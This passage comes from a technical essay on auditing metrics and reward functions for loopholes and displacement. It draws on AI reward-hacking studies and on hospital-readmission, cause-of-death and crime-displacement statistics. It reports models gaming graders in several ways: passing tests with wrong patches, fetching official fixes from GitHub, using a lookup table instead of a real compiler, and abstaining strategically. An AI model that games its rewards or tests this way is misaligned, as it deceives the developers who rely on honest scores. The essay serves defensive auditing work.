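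The researchers helped the models a good deal by selecting the legal passages for each strategy and cutting them down to the parts that mattered, whereas a lawyer has to find those parts among hundreds of thousands of pages. This help matters less for a metric, whose definition may be only a few pages long. The effort of checking matters more, because an expert had to grade the generated strategies and models were poor substitutes. Claude Sonnet 4 called 20 of the 36 strategies viable even after the researchers had deliberately broken them. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles took another approach in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025). They translated the law into formal rules and let simulated taxpayers explore them. The translation was their main bottleneck, but an auditor of a reward can often skip it because the definition already exists as code.

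Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, measured how many known loopholes a search finds. They took 32 real regulations that authorities had amended to close loopholes and removed the amendments. They gave a language model the old rules and the scoring rubric, without telling it to look for loopholes, and a hidden simulator scored the plans it proposed. After each round, the system added a patch to the rules for every loophole that had worked, so the model had to find something else.

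With reinforcement learning, the model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed. Without this training, the same model found 54% when the researchers drew the same total number of plans all at once. An auditor can therefore get most of the benefit by asking the model many times, without training it. The trained model's first ten strategies per regulation covered 60.9% of the loopholes, and the later ones added only 0.3 points. The discovery rate may be lower for unfamiliar rules, because the old loopholes were public and the model could have read about them.

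An attacker who sees only the published definition can find only the gaps in its text, and that text may omit a data filter like Cursor's. The attacker should therefore also get the whole inventory of exits.

### Hack agents

A hack agent works inside the environment, so it can find gaps that no document mentions. *MiMo-V2.6* describes how Xiaomi used one to screen its environments before training. The agent started with exploits from early experiments, such as recovering a finished solution from leftover files, and also searched for new ones. It found many exploits that Xiaomi had not seen during training and that the existing clean-up did not cover. Xiaomi fixed these and ran the agent again, which exposed more weaknesses. It repeated this process until the agent could not find a working exploit in any environment.

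Xiaomi still audited attempts throughout training, because the model kept changing and might find shortcuts that the screening had missed. A small share of the attempts during training were confirmed hacks.

An agent told to pass the tests dishonestly will look for ways to get full marks. It has no reason to look for exclusions, which usually give a neutral score. Such an agent would not have counted Composer's broken calls as a success, because they earned no reward. To find exclusions, the auditor should ask the agent for any ending that scores better than an honest failure.

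A hack agent can also report successes that aren't hacks. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, attacked 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports. A model passes a task if its patch, a set of code changes, makes the project's tests succeed. Rajan gave the attacking model the bug report, the key tests and the opening lines of the correct fix, and asked for patches that would pass without solving the problem. A passing patch counted as an exploit only if it behaved differently from the correct fix. Rajan checked this by comparing the text of the two patches and then running both on the same inputs.

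With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, at least one patch passed on 14 tasks. On three of these, every patch that passed was the correct fix, so the other 11 had a confirmed exploit. Rajan then repeated the attack three times with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, and three more times without showing it the fix.

| Attacker | Tasks that accepted any patch | Tasks that accepted a wrong patch | Wrong on a case from the bug report |
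|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown the fix | 14 of 49 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown the fix | 31 to 33 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 22 to 28 | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in every row, so the rise from 22.4% to 57.8% comes entirely from the attacker. Repeating the attack also helped. Each run with the fix visible found exploits for 28 or 29 tasks, but the three runs together found them for 35, so a single run missed about a fifth of those tasks.

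When the attacker had not seen the fix, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" (31%) were the correct fix, compared with 4% when it had. The shortest patch that passes the tests for a small bug is often the real repair, and the model may also have memorised the published solution. An audit that counted every passing patch as an exploit would therefore treat correct fixes as evidence of flawed tests. The 32.0% rate is probably the better guide to training, because a model in training doesn't see the reference fix either, though it gets many more attempts.

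A patch that differs from the reference isn't necessarily wrong, since a bug can have several good fixes. The last column of the table therefore counts a task only if the patch and the reference disagree on a case that the bug report describes. A person read Sonnet 4's passing patches but none of the stronger model's, and the patches they labelled as hacks give a rate of 16.3%. All 49 tasks come from two software projects, so these rates shouldn't be taken as typical of coding environments in general.

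### When the attack finds nothing

Rajan also ran an unsuccessful attack on Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark that grades scientific results such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. A hack agent had an hour for each task and was told to work out how the grader behaved and try at least three kinds of attack. It was not allowed to read the tests or tamper with the grading. It passed none of the 61 tasks it finished. If those were a random sample of similar tasks, the 95% upper confidence bound on the agent's success rate would be 4.8%.

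A different method then revealed flaws in the same benchmark. Rajan took the correct outputs for 40 tasks, damaged them in known ways, such as by rescaling them or blanking out values, and ran them through the real graders. Five graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table. This excluded the locations from the score, so a table with every location missing still got full marks.

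The hack agent had finished four of these five tasks and scored zero on all four. It probably never came close to exploiting the gaps, because a model must get most of the answer right before it can gain from a part that the grader ignores. A more capable model could get enough right to exploit them.

Damaging a good answer takes little effort and doesn't need a language model, so an auditor can do it right after scoring the trivial policies. It also works for metrics outside AI. For example, an auditor can take the record of a patient who met the four-hour target, change one fact at a time, and recompute the result. Changing the destination from a suitable ward to an unsuitable bed leaves the result the same, which shows that the target doesn't account for where the patient went.

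A clean result also establishes less when the hack agent makes few attempts. Suppose one attempt in a thousand finds a weakness that many environments share. A hack agent that makes 100 attempts has a 90% chance of missing it. One training step in Xiaomi's pipeline includes about 25,000 attempts, about 25 of which would find the weakness, and each rewarded exploit would make another more likely.

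A clean result is still good evidence that the routes the attacker tried are closed, which is what a developer needs to know after a repair. To judge how much more it shows, a reader needs to know which model attacked, what it could see, how many attempts it made and what counted as a success.

The auditor can also plant a few known gaps and count how many the attacker finds. Suppose the attacker finds 61% of them, the rate that Liu and colleagues measured for old regulations, and the auditor initially thinks it equally likely that the definition does or doesn't contain a gap of this kind. After a clean result, the probability of a gap is

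(0.5 × 0.39) / (0.5 × 0.39 + 0.5) = 28%

A second clean run would lower this to 13% only if the attacker's misses were random. In that experiment they mostly weren't, since strategies after the tenth found almost nothing new. The money for a second run is usually better spent on a different kind of attacker.

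## Watching the categories next to the measured one

Attacking a definition before launch finds only some of its gaps. Once people or models respond to the metric, the auditor also has to watch which categories their cases move into. The best time to start is just before someone tightens the definition, because the change gives the scored party a new reason to move cases, and an auditor who starts counting afterwards has no baseline. For instance, only someone who knew Composer's earlier edit rate could see that it had fallen.

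Suppose a developer tests a model on factual questions and is about to penalise wrong answers. The auditor would take four steps:

1. Before the change, write down the neighbouring and residual categories. Here they might be "I don't know", an answer that names two candidates, a question back to the user, a reply cut off by the token limit, and a reply that the grader can't read.
2. Measure the share of replies in each category over several versions of the model, and note how much it normally varies.
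3. For an overlap period, score the same replies under both the old and the new definition.
4. After the change, plot all the shares together, including the residual ones.

The auditor has to name the categories in advance because, among enough categories, one will rise by chance. With 20 independent categories and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police forces, similarly says that researchers studying whether crime has moved need a "logically specifiable reason" to expect it in a particular place. That place need not be nearby, since street prostitution, for example, may shift to an existing market across town. An auditor can still look at unnamed categories, but should check any rise there on new data.

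Auditors often need to split residual categories before measuring a baseline. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of how models respond to stated scoring rules, codes a reply as an abstention if a reasoning model reaches the token limit while still thinking. A rise in abstentions could therefore reflect more admissions of ignorance or more replies cut off at the limit. The study also uses a simple text rule that counts a reply as an abstention if its first sentence contains a phrase such as "not sure" or "unknown". This rule would misclassify a correct answer that begins "The Tomb of the Unknown Soldier", though the study's main grader, a language model, probably would not.

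### Right, wrong and not attempted

Factual questions are a good case for this kind of monitoring because a few categories cover every response. SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, has three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. The three shares add up to 100%, so a model can lower its share of incorrect answers by declining more questions, without knowing any more. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives these shares for two of the company's models, and the last two rows of the table are calculated from them.

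| SimpleQA result | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Not attempted | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, among questions attempted | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, among questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

The share of questions answered wrongly is 49 percentage points lower for the newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, but the share answered correctly is also two points lower. The share not attempted is 51 points higher, which accounts for both differences. OpenAI considers the newer model's result better because a confident error does more harm than an admission of ignorance. That is a reasonable judgement about what users need, but it isn't evidence that the newer model knows more.

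The usual grading rule encourages models to guess rather than abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's post of the same name, considers graders that give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Under this rule, abstaining is never the best choice, because only an answer can earn a point. The paper found that the vast majority of popular evaluations grade this way.

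A penalty changes the calculation. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one costs c and an abstention earns 0, then a guess with probability p of being right earns on average

p − c(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3, when it is more than 75% sure. An honest model with unchanged knowledge will therefore abstain more after the penalty is introduced. The auditor should estimate that increase beforehand, for example from the share of questions on which the model's confidence is below the new threshold, and look for abstentions beyond the estimate.

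*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark with a penalty of this kind. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs the benchmark and says it doesn't penalize refusing to answer. The score, from −100 to 100, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so subtracting it from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. In results from spring 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but a score of only 20, so about 37% of its answers were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 55% accuracy and a score of 33, so about 22% were wrong. The two models knew about the same amount, but GPT-5.5 guessed far more often.

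The benchmark's separate hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. In later results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, and a score of 43. It therefore answered about 24% of the questions wrong, which makes its hallucination rate about 73%. A policy of declining every question would have a rate of 0%, lower than both models.

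*KGHaluBench* (2026) is a closer match. It tests models on facts from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave answers that fitted the subject in 38.80% of cases. Llama hallucinated in 30.00% and Gemma in 58.67%, so Llama must have abstained in 31.20% and Gemma in 2.53%. The difference in abstention therefore accounts for the whole difference in hallucination. Three other models declined between 49% and 56% of the questions, enough to make them much less useful.

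A developer can avoid confusing knowledge with caution by reporting them separately. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on Arabic-centred language models, plots a measure of correct answering against how often each model abstains when it doesn't answer correctly. The report's own six models usually abstained in those cases, while most of the open models in the comparison guessed.

Even the error rate among attempted questions isn't a fair comparison, because each model chooses which questions to attempt. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) points out that when a method abstains more, it answers fewer and easier questions. The paper therefore compares error rates at matched *coverage*, the share of questions answered, by adjusting one method's abstention threshold until it answers about as many questions as the other. It also plots the error rate at every level of coverage,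 so the result doesn't depend on a single threshold.

In OpenAI's figures, gpt-5-thinking-mini answers 48% of the questions and gets 54% of those wrong. If o4-mini also answered only 48% and kept all its correct answers, it would have 24 right and 24 wrong per hundred questions, an error rate of 50%. If it dropped questions at random, its error rate would stay at 76%. The published shares don't measure how well o4-mini could choose which questions to skip, so they can't establish which model would do better if both answered the same share.

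### Scoring the same cases twice

When a definition changes, part of the change in a result comes from the new rule and part from changes in how people or models behave. Scoring the same cases under both rules separates the two effects. Health statisticians have long done this because each revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) moves some deaths from one cause to another.

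The United States switched from the ninth revision to the tenth with deaths in 1999. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, took death certificates from 1996 that already had a cause under the old rules and coded them again under the new ones. For each cause they calculated a comparability ratio:

comparability ratio = deaths under the new rules / deaths under the old rules

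For influenza and pneumonia, the ratio was 0.6982. Recorded deaths from this cause fell from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999, an apparent drop of 30.7%. But multiplying the 1998 figure by the ratio gives 64,144, so the drop on a comparable basis was only 0.7%. Pneumonia often follows from another illness, and the new rules attribute many more of these deaths to that illness. The reassigned deaths were counted under heart disease, stroke, cancer and several other causes.

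Some deaths moved into residual categories. The old rules counted an unexplained fracture as a fall, but the new ones put it under "exposure to unspecified factor". This change was the main reason recorded deaths from falls dropped by about 16%, even though the deaths in the sample were the same.

A ratio can be close to 1 even when many deaths have changed category. The ratio for cancer was 1.0068, but the category gained many deaths formerly coded as pneumonia and lost others to HIV or to growths of uncertain behaviour. An auditor therefore needs the full cross-tabulation, with the old categories in the rows and the new ones in the columns.

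The ratio can also go out of date. For Alzheimer's disease it was 1.5536 in 1996, because the new rules counted nearly all the deaths that the old rules had classified as presenile dementia. Deaths in that category then rose quickly, and by 1998 the ratio was probably at least 1.69. Anderson and colleagues thought it could reach 1.8 or 1.9 in 1999. If so, the 1996 ratio would have corrected for only part of the jump. For an AI metric, the auditor can keep scoring a small random sample under the old definition after the overlap period ends.

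An overlap study can have exclusions of its own. The recoded sample covered 80% of the deaths in 1996, because the software rejected about a fifth of the certificates and staff couldn't code most of them by hand in time. The rejected certificates included maternal deaths and some rare causes, for which the report gives no ratios.

If the old records are detailed enough, no ratio is needed. The CDC, the US public health agency, has recalculated figures for some causes of death from 1980 to 1998 using old codes that match the new categories more closely. An AI developer can go further by keeping every raw reply and regrading the old ones under the new rule.

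Artificial Analysis faced the same problem in October 2026, when it removed saturated questions, which models had largely mastered, from its benchmark. If a model had answered 60 of 100 questions correctly and the update removed ten of those 60, its score would fall from 60% to 56% (50 of 90) even though the model hadn't changed. Artificial Analysis shows results under both versions and notes that most models score lower because the question set changed, not because the models got worse.

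A recoded death can't respond to the new rule, whereas a model in training can. The auditor should therefore split the change in a score into two steps:

total change = (old replies, new rule − old replies, old rule) + (new replies, new rule − old replies, new rule)

The first bracket is the effect of the definition and the second is the effect of changed replies. If 30% of the old replies are wrong under the old rule and 35% are wrong under the new one, the new rule adds five points to the error rate. If 20% of the new model's replies are wrong under the new rule, the changed replies reduced errors by 15 points, although the published rate fell by only ten. The auditor then has to find out which categories those 15 points moved to.

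### Testing for an inflow

An *interrupted time series* compares a category's share after a change with the trend before it. A common version fits this equation to weekly data:

share = a + b × week + c × (0 before the change, 1 after) + d × (weeks since the change)

Here a is the starting level, b is the old trend, c is the sudden jump and d is any change in the trend. Suppose abstentions rose by half a percentage point a week and reached 14% in the last week before a new penalty. Two weeks later, the old trend would give 15%. If the actual share is 24%, the excess is nine points. An upgrade to the model might have caused some of that excess, so the auditor also needs a comparison group that the penalty doesn't affect. If abstentions in that group are two points above their own trend, the penalty's estimated effect is seven points.

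Finding a suitable comparison group is the hard part in reinforcement learning. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* requires comparison areas to be free of contamination from the intervention. Two sets of questions answered by the same model don't meet this condition, because training on one set changes the weights used to answer the other. A cleaner comparison is a second copy of the model that starts from the same weights and keeps training under the old reward. Even a short run takes computing time, but it shows what would have happened without the change.

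Cases can also pile up just outside a threshold, which statisticians call *bunching*. Suppose a metric penalises a wrong answer only if the model states at least 80% confidence. Suppose also that 160 wrong answers have a stated confidence of 75% to 79% and 42 have 80% to 84%, while the surrounding five-point bands have about 100 each. That is about 60 more than expected just below the threshold and 58 fewer just above it. The close match suggests that the model lowered its stated confidence on about 60 answers to avoid the penalty.

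People and models both favour round numbers, so values may bunch even before anyone sets a threshold. The auditor should compare the same bands before and after the change. NHTSA's $1,000 damage threshold would allow another comparison, because it matters only for minor crashes in which another driver hits the automated vehicle. If companies lowered their estimates slightly, values just above $1,000 would be unusually rare in those crashes. Checking for bunching won't reveal cases whose values were changed by a large amount, or cases that a dispatcher relabelled without changing any number.

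### The weighted displacement quotient

Crime researchers have a measure for whether a crackdown in one area pushed crime into the next. Bowers and Johnson introduced the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ) in 2003, in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*. It uses crime counts from the target area (A), a neighbouring zone (B) and a comparison area (C), before (0) and after (1) the intervention:

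WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

Dividing by the comparison area's count removes a trend that affects the whole city. Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement*, describes how to read the result when crime in the target area has gone down:

| Quotient | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | The neighbouring zone improved more than the target |
| 0 to 1 | The neighbouring zone also improved, but less |
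| −1 to 0 | Some crime moved, but less than the target's reduction |
| Below −1 | The neighbouring zone worsened more than the target improved |

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Illustration of the Use of the GE, NE, WDQ, and TNE* applies the quotient to a policing project in Lancashire, England. Crimes in the target area fell from 207 to 110 and in the neighbouring zone from 178 to 157, while the comparison area went from 308 to 318. The calculation is

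(157/318 − 178/308) / (110/318 − 207/308) = (−0.084) / (−0.326) = 0.26

The Center reports 0.411, but the value calculated from its own counts is 0.26. Either value means the neighbouring zone also improved, though by less than the target area.

Bowers and Johnson's condition that crime must have fallen in the target area is easy to overlook. If crime rises in both areas relative to the comparison area, the numerator and denominator are both positive, and the quotient looks like a success. If the target area barely changes, the denominator is close to zero and the quotient can take almost any value. The auditor should check the numerator and denominator before dividing them.

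A bigger weakness is that the quotient has no margin of error. Wheeler (2018), in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, explains that he couldn't construct confidence intervals for it, so Wheeler and Ratcliffe proposed a difference that does have a standard error. It adds the target area's change to the neighbouring zone's change, after subtracting the change in a comparison area from each. Wheeler, in *Using weights in regression examples*, uses the Lancashire counts with a separate comparison area for the neighbouring zone, where crimes go from 150 to 140. The difference is then

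(−97 − 10) + (−21 + 10) = −107 − 11 = −118

If the counts are independent and vary as rare events usually do, the variance of each count is about equal to the count. The standard error is then the square root of the sum of all eight counts, or about 40, so the project as a whole prevented roughly 40 to 196 crimes. For the neighbouring zone alone, the estimate is −11 with a standard error of 25, which gives a 95% interval from −60 to +38. The counts are therefore compatible with some crime having moved next door, even though the quotient of 0.26 suggests that the benefits spilled over.

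The method also works for open-ended counts, such as risky commands per agent session, where the neighbouring category could be commands run through a different tool. It adds little when the categories are shares that must sum to one. For example, wrong answers fell by 49 points and non-attempts rose by 51 between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini. If the comparison group stays constant, the quotient is 51 / −49 = −1.04, which is the offset ratio with a minus sign.

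Cahill studied five housing redevelopment sites in Milwaukee and Washington using two rings around each, one out to 1,000 feet and the other from 1,000 to 2,000 feet. An auditor can arrange categories the same way, with "I don't know" in the near ring and timeouts in the far one, to see whether a model that loses its easiest way to avoid answering switches to a harder one. Cahill treats the quotient as descriptive. It was designed for cases without long records before and after the change, so a developer who has those records should use a time series instead.

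### Exploits that change route

Displacement also happens when blocking one way of cheating leads agents to use another. Zarov and colleagues saw this when they trained Avalon-M1 on OpenSWE, an environment of software repair tasks. Each task came with the project's full version history, which included later changes, so an agent could look up the official fix. The team removed all history after the task's starting point. In one audit after that, the agent fetched the project or the fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions had an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

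The fetching sessions therefore earned about 87% of all the reward in that audit. The average over all 66 sessions was 0.24, and it would have been about 0.05 if the fetching sessions had scored like the rest. This suggests checking any repair against the model's average reward, which should fall for a while after a route it was using is closed. If the reward hardly moves, the model may have another route, or the closed one may not have mattered much.

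The same thing happened in SWE-rebench V2, another software environment, where 11 of the 19 full rewards came from network fetches. In a task to write a C compiler, the tests used copies of the programs with new names and spacing to catch stored answers. One agent ignored names and spacing when it looked up its answers. Its table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, against 289 for the best genuine compiler. The table failed on 98.6% of programs once the team also changed how constants and expressions were written.

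An auditor can count sessions by where the agent got its solution: version history, the network, a package registry, a stored table or its own work. Zarov and colleagues searched their logs for several signs of these routes, including version-control commands that reached past the task's starting point and downloads from code-hosting sites. "Own work" is the residual category, so it will include any cheating that nobody recognises. The auditor should read a sample of the best-scoring sessions in that category in every audit.

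The 24 sessions don't show by themselves that the network fetches were new. Some agents may have used the network while the history was still open, and the account of this audit gives only the count after the repair. Zarov and colleagues conclude from their wider experience that closing one route often displaced a hack instead of removing it. Lasting repairs therefore need more than closing each route as it appears. Measuring this displacement would also require the count before the repair, so the auditor should record the use of every known route, even while only one is popular.

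### When the neighbour rises for a good reason

A rise in a neighbouring category doesn't prove an escape. A harder batch of questions, for example, can raise both errors and abstentions. Abstentions can also rise because a model gets better at recognising what it doesn't know. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that its o1 models, which reason before answering, declined questions more often than the GPT-4o models, and suggested that the o1 models may use their reasoning to notice gaps in their knowledge. The repair can cause a rise too, since some of Zarov and colleagues' hardened environments rejected honest programs.

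To tell these apart, the auditor can take a random sample of the moved cases and judge them under the old rule. For factual questions, this means making the model answer those it declined and grading the answers. If most are wrong, the abstentions were sensible. If many are right, the model is withholding correct answers from its users.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives figures for one model, Qwen3-8B, before and after training. The reward was 1 for a correct answer or an explicit admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. Always saying "I don't know" would have earned the full reward, but the trained model abstained on only 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

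On PopQA, the accuracy of attempted answers rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, but the model attempted only 44.8% of the questions. It answered 18.0% of all questions correctly, down from at most 22.3%. If training didn't change the answers it still gave, at most 4.3 of the 55.2 percentage points of abstentions, or 8%, replaced correct answers. With random abstention, about 22% of abstentions would have replaced correct answers. On GPQA, the same calculation gives 19%, compared with 49% for random abstention. Under a rule that penalises an error as much as it rewards a correct answer, declining those questions was the right choice on average in both sets, because fewer than half of the answers would have been correct.

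The published totals for OpenAI's two models don't allow such a calculation. o4-mini could have correctly answered anywhere from none to nearly half of the 52% of questions that gpt-5-thinking-mini declined. OpenAI could settle this by counting the questions in each combination of the two models' grades.

As with other excluded cases, a small random sample is enough. The auditor should draw it from questions that the earlier version attempted and the later one declined, because only these have moved into the excluded category.

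The auditor can also include questions whose right response is known in advance. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about things that don't exist, so abstaining is always correct. Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated in 7.3% of cases and Gemma 3 in 73.3%. But the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, which suggests that some of their apparent reliability is general reluctance to answer. A rise in abstentions on invented concepts, with no change on real ones, would be much better evidence of improvement.

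For long agentic tasks, the auditor can't simply force an answer, because the agent may have stopped after hours of work. The closest substitute is to run the earlier version on a sample of the tasks that the new version abandoned or answered with a question, and grade it under the old rule. If the earlier version fails nearly all of them, the new version probably missed few successes by stopping.

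## Checking that totals still add up

A rise in a neighbouring category suggests where cases have gone, but the auditor also needs to know whether it is large enough to explain the fall in the measured one. A conservation check compares both changes with a total that contains them:

change in total = change in measured category + change in neighbouring categories + unexplained remainder

If the bad events became rarer, the total falls along with the measured category, but if they were only relabelled, the neighbouring categories rise and the total stays the same. A large remainder usually means that the auditor has missed a neighbouring category or that the categories overlap.

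Some totals are fixed. A test of 100 questions has 100 outcomes whatever the model does, so the auditor has to include the good outcome as a category, as SimpleQA does with correct answers. In training, the fixed total could be the number of episodes started, and within a single task, the number of records in a database. Counts of unwanted events, such as return visits to a hospital, can fall, so a change in the total is itself evidence.

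### Choosing the total

Suppose a hospital discharges 2,000 heart patients a year, and its managers are held accountable for how many it readmits within 30 days. Readmissions fall from 400 to 300, while visits in which staff treat a returning patient without admitting them rise from 150 to 230.

The obvious total to check is all return visits within 30 days, which fell from 550 to 530. Relabelling can't change this total, because each return adds one visit whether or not the hospital admits the patient. The number of "serious" returns would be a poor total because it falls when someone grades a case as less serious.

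The total must also include the cases that the scored party is likely to move outside the metric. A count of return visits to this one hospital would miss patients it sends elsewhere, and a 30-day limit would miss anyone who comes back on day 31. A wider total catches more of these cases but adds noise. By the same square-root rule as for the Lancashire crime counts, a real drop in return visits from 550 to 450 would be about three standard errors, since √(550 + 450) is about 32. If the auditor instead used all 20,000 medical appointments that these patients have in a year, the standard error would be about 200, so preventing the same 100 visits would change the total by only half a standard error, too little to distinguish from noise.

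### The offset ratio and its margin of error

For this hospital, the offset ratio (the neighbours' rise divided by the measured fall) is 80 / 100 = 0.8. The ratio is 0 if the neighbours didn't rise and 1 if they rose by as much as the measured category fell. If the remainder is zero, the total falls by (1 − ratio) times the measured fall, which here is 0.2 × 100 = 20 visits.

A simple plus-or-minus margin is unreliable for a ratio when the denominator is itself uncertain. Fieller's method tests each candidate ratio R instead. If R is the true ratio, 80 − 100R should be close to zero. Its standard error is

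√((150 + 230) + R² × (400 + 300))

Values of R from 0.37 to 1.82 put 80 − 100R within 1.96 standard errors of zero, so the hospital may have prevented more than half of the missing readmissions, or none of them. Pooling ten such hospitals would narrow the range to between 0.64 and 1.00. Even that range is too narrow, because some patients return several times and their visits aren't independent.

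### Readmissions in American hospitals

The invented hospital example is based on a real policy of Medicare, the US public insurer that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began publishing hospitals' 30-day readmission rates in 2009. The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program followed in 2010, and since 2012 it has cut Medicare payments by up to 3% for hospitals with more readmissions than expected. It first covered heart failure, heart attacks and pneumonia. In fiscal year 2019 it penalised 82% of hospitals.

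The metric counts only inpatient readmissions. It excludes visits where the emergency department treats the patient and sends them home. It also excludes *observation stays*, which are short hospital stays that Medicare pays for under different rules. An observation patient may be in an ordinary ward bed, so sometimes only the billing distinguishes the stay from a readmission.

Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Hospital revisits within 30 days after discharge for medical conditions*, added the excluded visits back. They studied about three million hospital stays for the three conditions among Medicare patients aged 65 or over, from January 2012 to September 2015. They estimated the rate of return visits for each month, adjusted for age, sex, race and other illnesses, and then fitted a straight line to the monthly rates. The table gives the monthly change per 100,000 discharges,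 with 95% confidence intervals. The sums and remainders are calculated from the published figures.

| Monthly change per 100,000 discharges | Every return visit | First return visit only |
|---|---|---|
| Readmissions | −23 (−35 to −12) | −13 (−23 to −2) |
| Emergency visits | +23 (15 to 32) | +22 (14 to 29) |
| Observation stays | +22 (20 to 25) | +22 (19 to 24) |
| Sum of the three | +22 | +31 |
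| Total as reported | +23 (10 to 35) | +16 (6 to 26) |
| Remainder | +1 | −15 |

When every visit is counted, the categories add up to the total within rounding error. Over the whole period, hospitals had about one fewer readmission and two more visits of other kinds per 100 discharges. The offset ratio is 45 / 23, or about 2.0. Fieller's method gives a range of roughly 1.2 to 4.0 if the three estimates are independent. Relabelling alone can't produce a ratio above 1, so about half of the extra visits must come from elsewhere, such as patients who previously would not have come back.

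In the other column, the remainder is nearly as large as the total because the categories count some cases twice. That column's total includes only a patient's first return of any kind, but each category includes the patient's first return of that kind. A patient who visits the emergency department and is in a ward a week later therefore adds one to the total and one to each of two categories. In the raw counts, the three categories sum to 944,802, while the total is 840,114. Computing the offset ratio from these categories would give 3.4.

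*Post-discharge acute care and outcomes following readmission reduction initiatives* (Khera, Wang and colleagues, 2020) avoids double counting by placing each patient in one group according to the most intensive care they received. The data cover 2008 to 2016. The table shows the average yearly change in percentage points and the offset ratio calculated from it.

| Condition | Readmitted | Observation stay only | Emergency visit only | Offset ratio |
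|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | −0.51 | +0.13 | +0.04 | 0.33 |
| Heart attack | −0.44 | +0.23 | +0.14 | 0.84 |
| Pneumonia | −0.33 | +0.11 | +0.06 | 0.52 |

These ratios are all below 1. The paper concludes that total care after discharge was unchanged, but its results show a significant fall for heart failure and pneumonia. Only heart attacks showed no significant change. The disagreement with Wadhera and colleagues comes partly from counting patients rather than visits, and partly from the longer period, which includes the time just after the programme was announced in 2010, when readmissions fell fastest. An offset ratio is therefore hard to interpret without its time period and unit.

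Figueroa and colleagues (2019) found a similar shift in admissions that good primary care can usually prevent, such as those for dehydration. They used a random 20% of Medicare claims from 2011 to 2015. According to the summary in NEJM Clinician, observation stays offset 75% of the fall in avoidable admissions. Healio's *Observational stays for ambulatory care-sensitive conditions on the rise* (2019) reports that these admissions fell from 5,517 to 4,158 per 100,000 beneficiaries over the period, while observation stays rose from 3,743 to 4,718. Avoidable admissions fell by 25%, but the two categories together fell by only 4%.

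### Why the count moved

None of this shows that hospitals reclassified patients to avoid penalties. Observation stays were rising before the programme began, and other Medicare policies encouraged them. Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, point to audits that led Medicare to refuse payment for short admissions, and to a later rule that generally advised against admitting patients whose stay would cross fewer than two midnights.

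Cases outside the metric help separate these explanations. If hospitals were responding only to the 30-day limit, care should change before day 30 and not after. But Khera and colleagues found that observation stays for heart failure and pneumonia patients rose about as fast between days 31 and 90 as in the first 30 days. Observation stays rose faster in the first 30 days only for heart attack patients.

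In *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays*, Wright and colleagues (2023) compared the conditions the programme targeted with other conditions. The share of observation stays grew similarly in both groups between the programme's announcement and the first penalties. In the two years after the penalties began, it grew only 0.02 percentage points a month faster for the targeted conditions, a difference of about half a point in all.

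*Assessment of Hospital Readmissions from the Emergency Department* (2020) found a more specific effect in 1.9 million return visits to emergency departments in California, Florida and New York. Compared with other patients, those with the targeted conditions became 0.9 percentage points less likely to be readmitted at such a visit, from a starting rate of 65.8%. The fall was 1.1 points among patients whose symptoms usually call for admission. The programme therefore probably caused a small part of the shift, and billing rules may explain much of the rest. *Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective* (2023) argues that the metric is flawed even if every hospital follows the billing rules, because those rules exclude stays from the count.

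A change in demand can also make a policy look successful. According to Sabbatini and colleagues, readmissions fell more in hospitals exempt from the programme than in those it covered. They also cite a similar fall in Canada, which has no such programme. The auditor therefore needs a comparison group before crediting a policy with a lower total.

The same study describes a problem with adjusted totals. In 2011, CMS raised the number of diagnoses a hospital could list on a claim from 9 to 25. Patients then looked sicker on paper, so the adjusted readmission rate fell even if the same patients came back. Earlier research attributed half to two-thirds of the fall after the programme's announcement to this change. An auditor should check the raw counts first, because relabelling can change an adjusted total even when it can't change the raw one.

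### Whether patients came to harm

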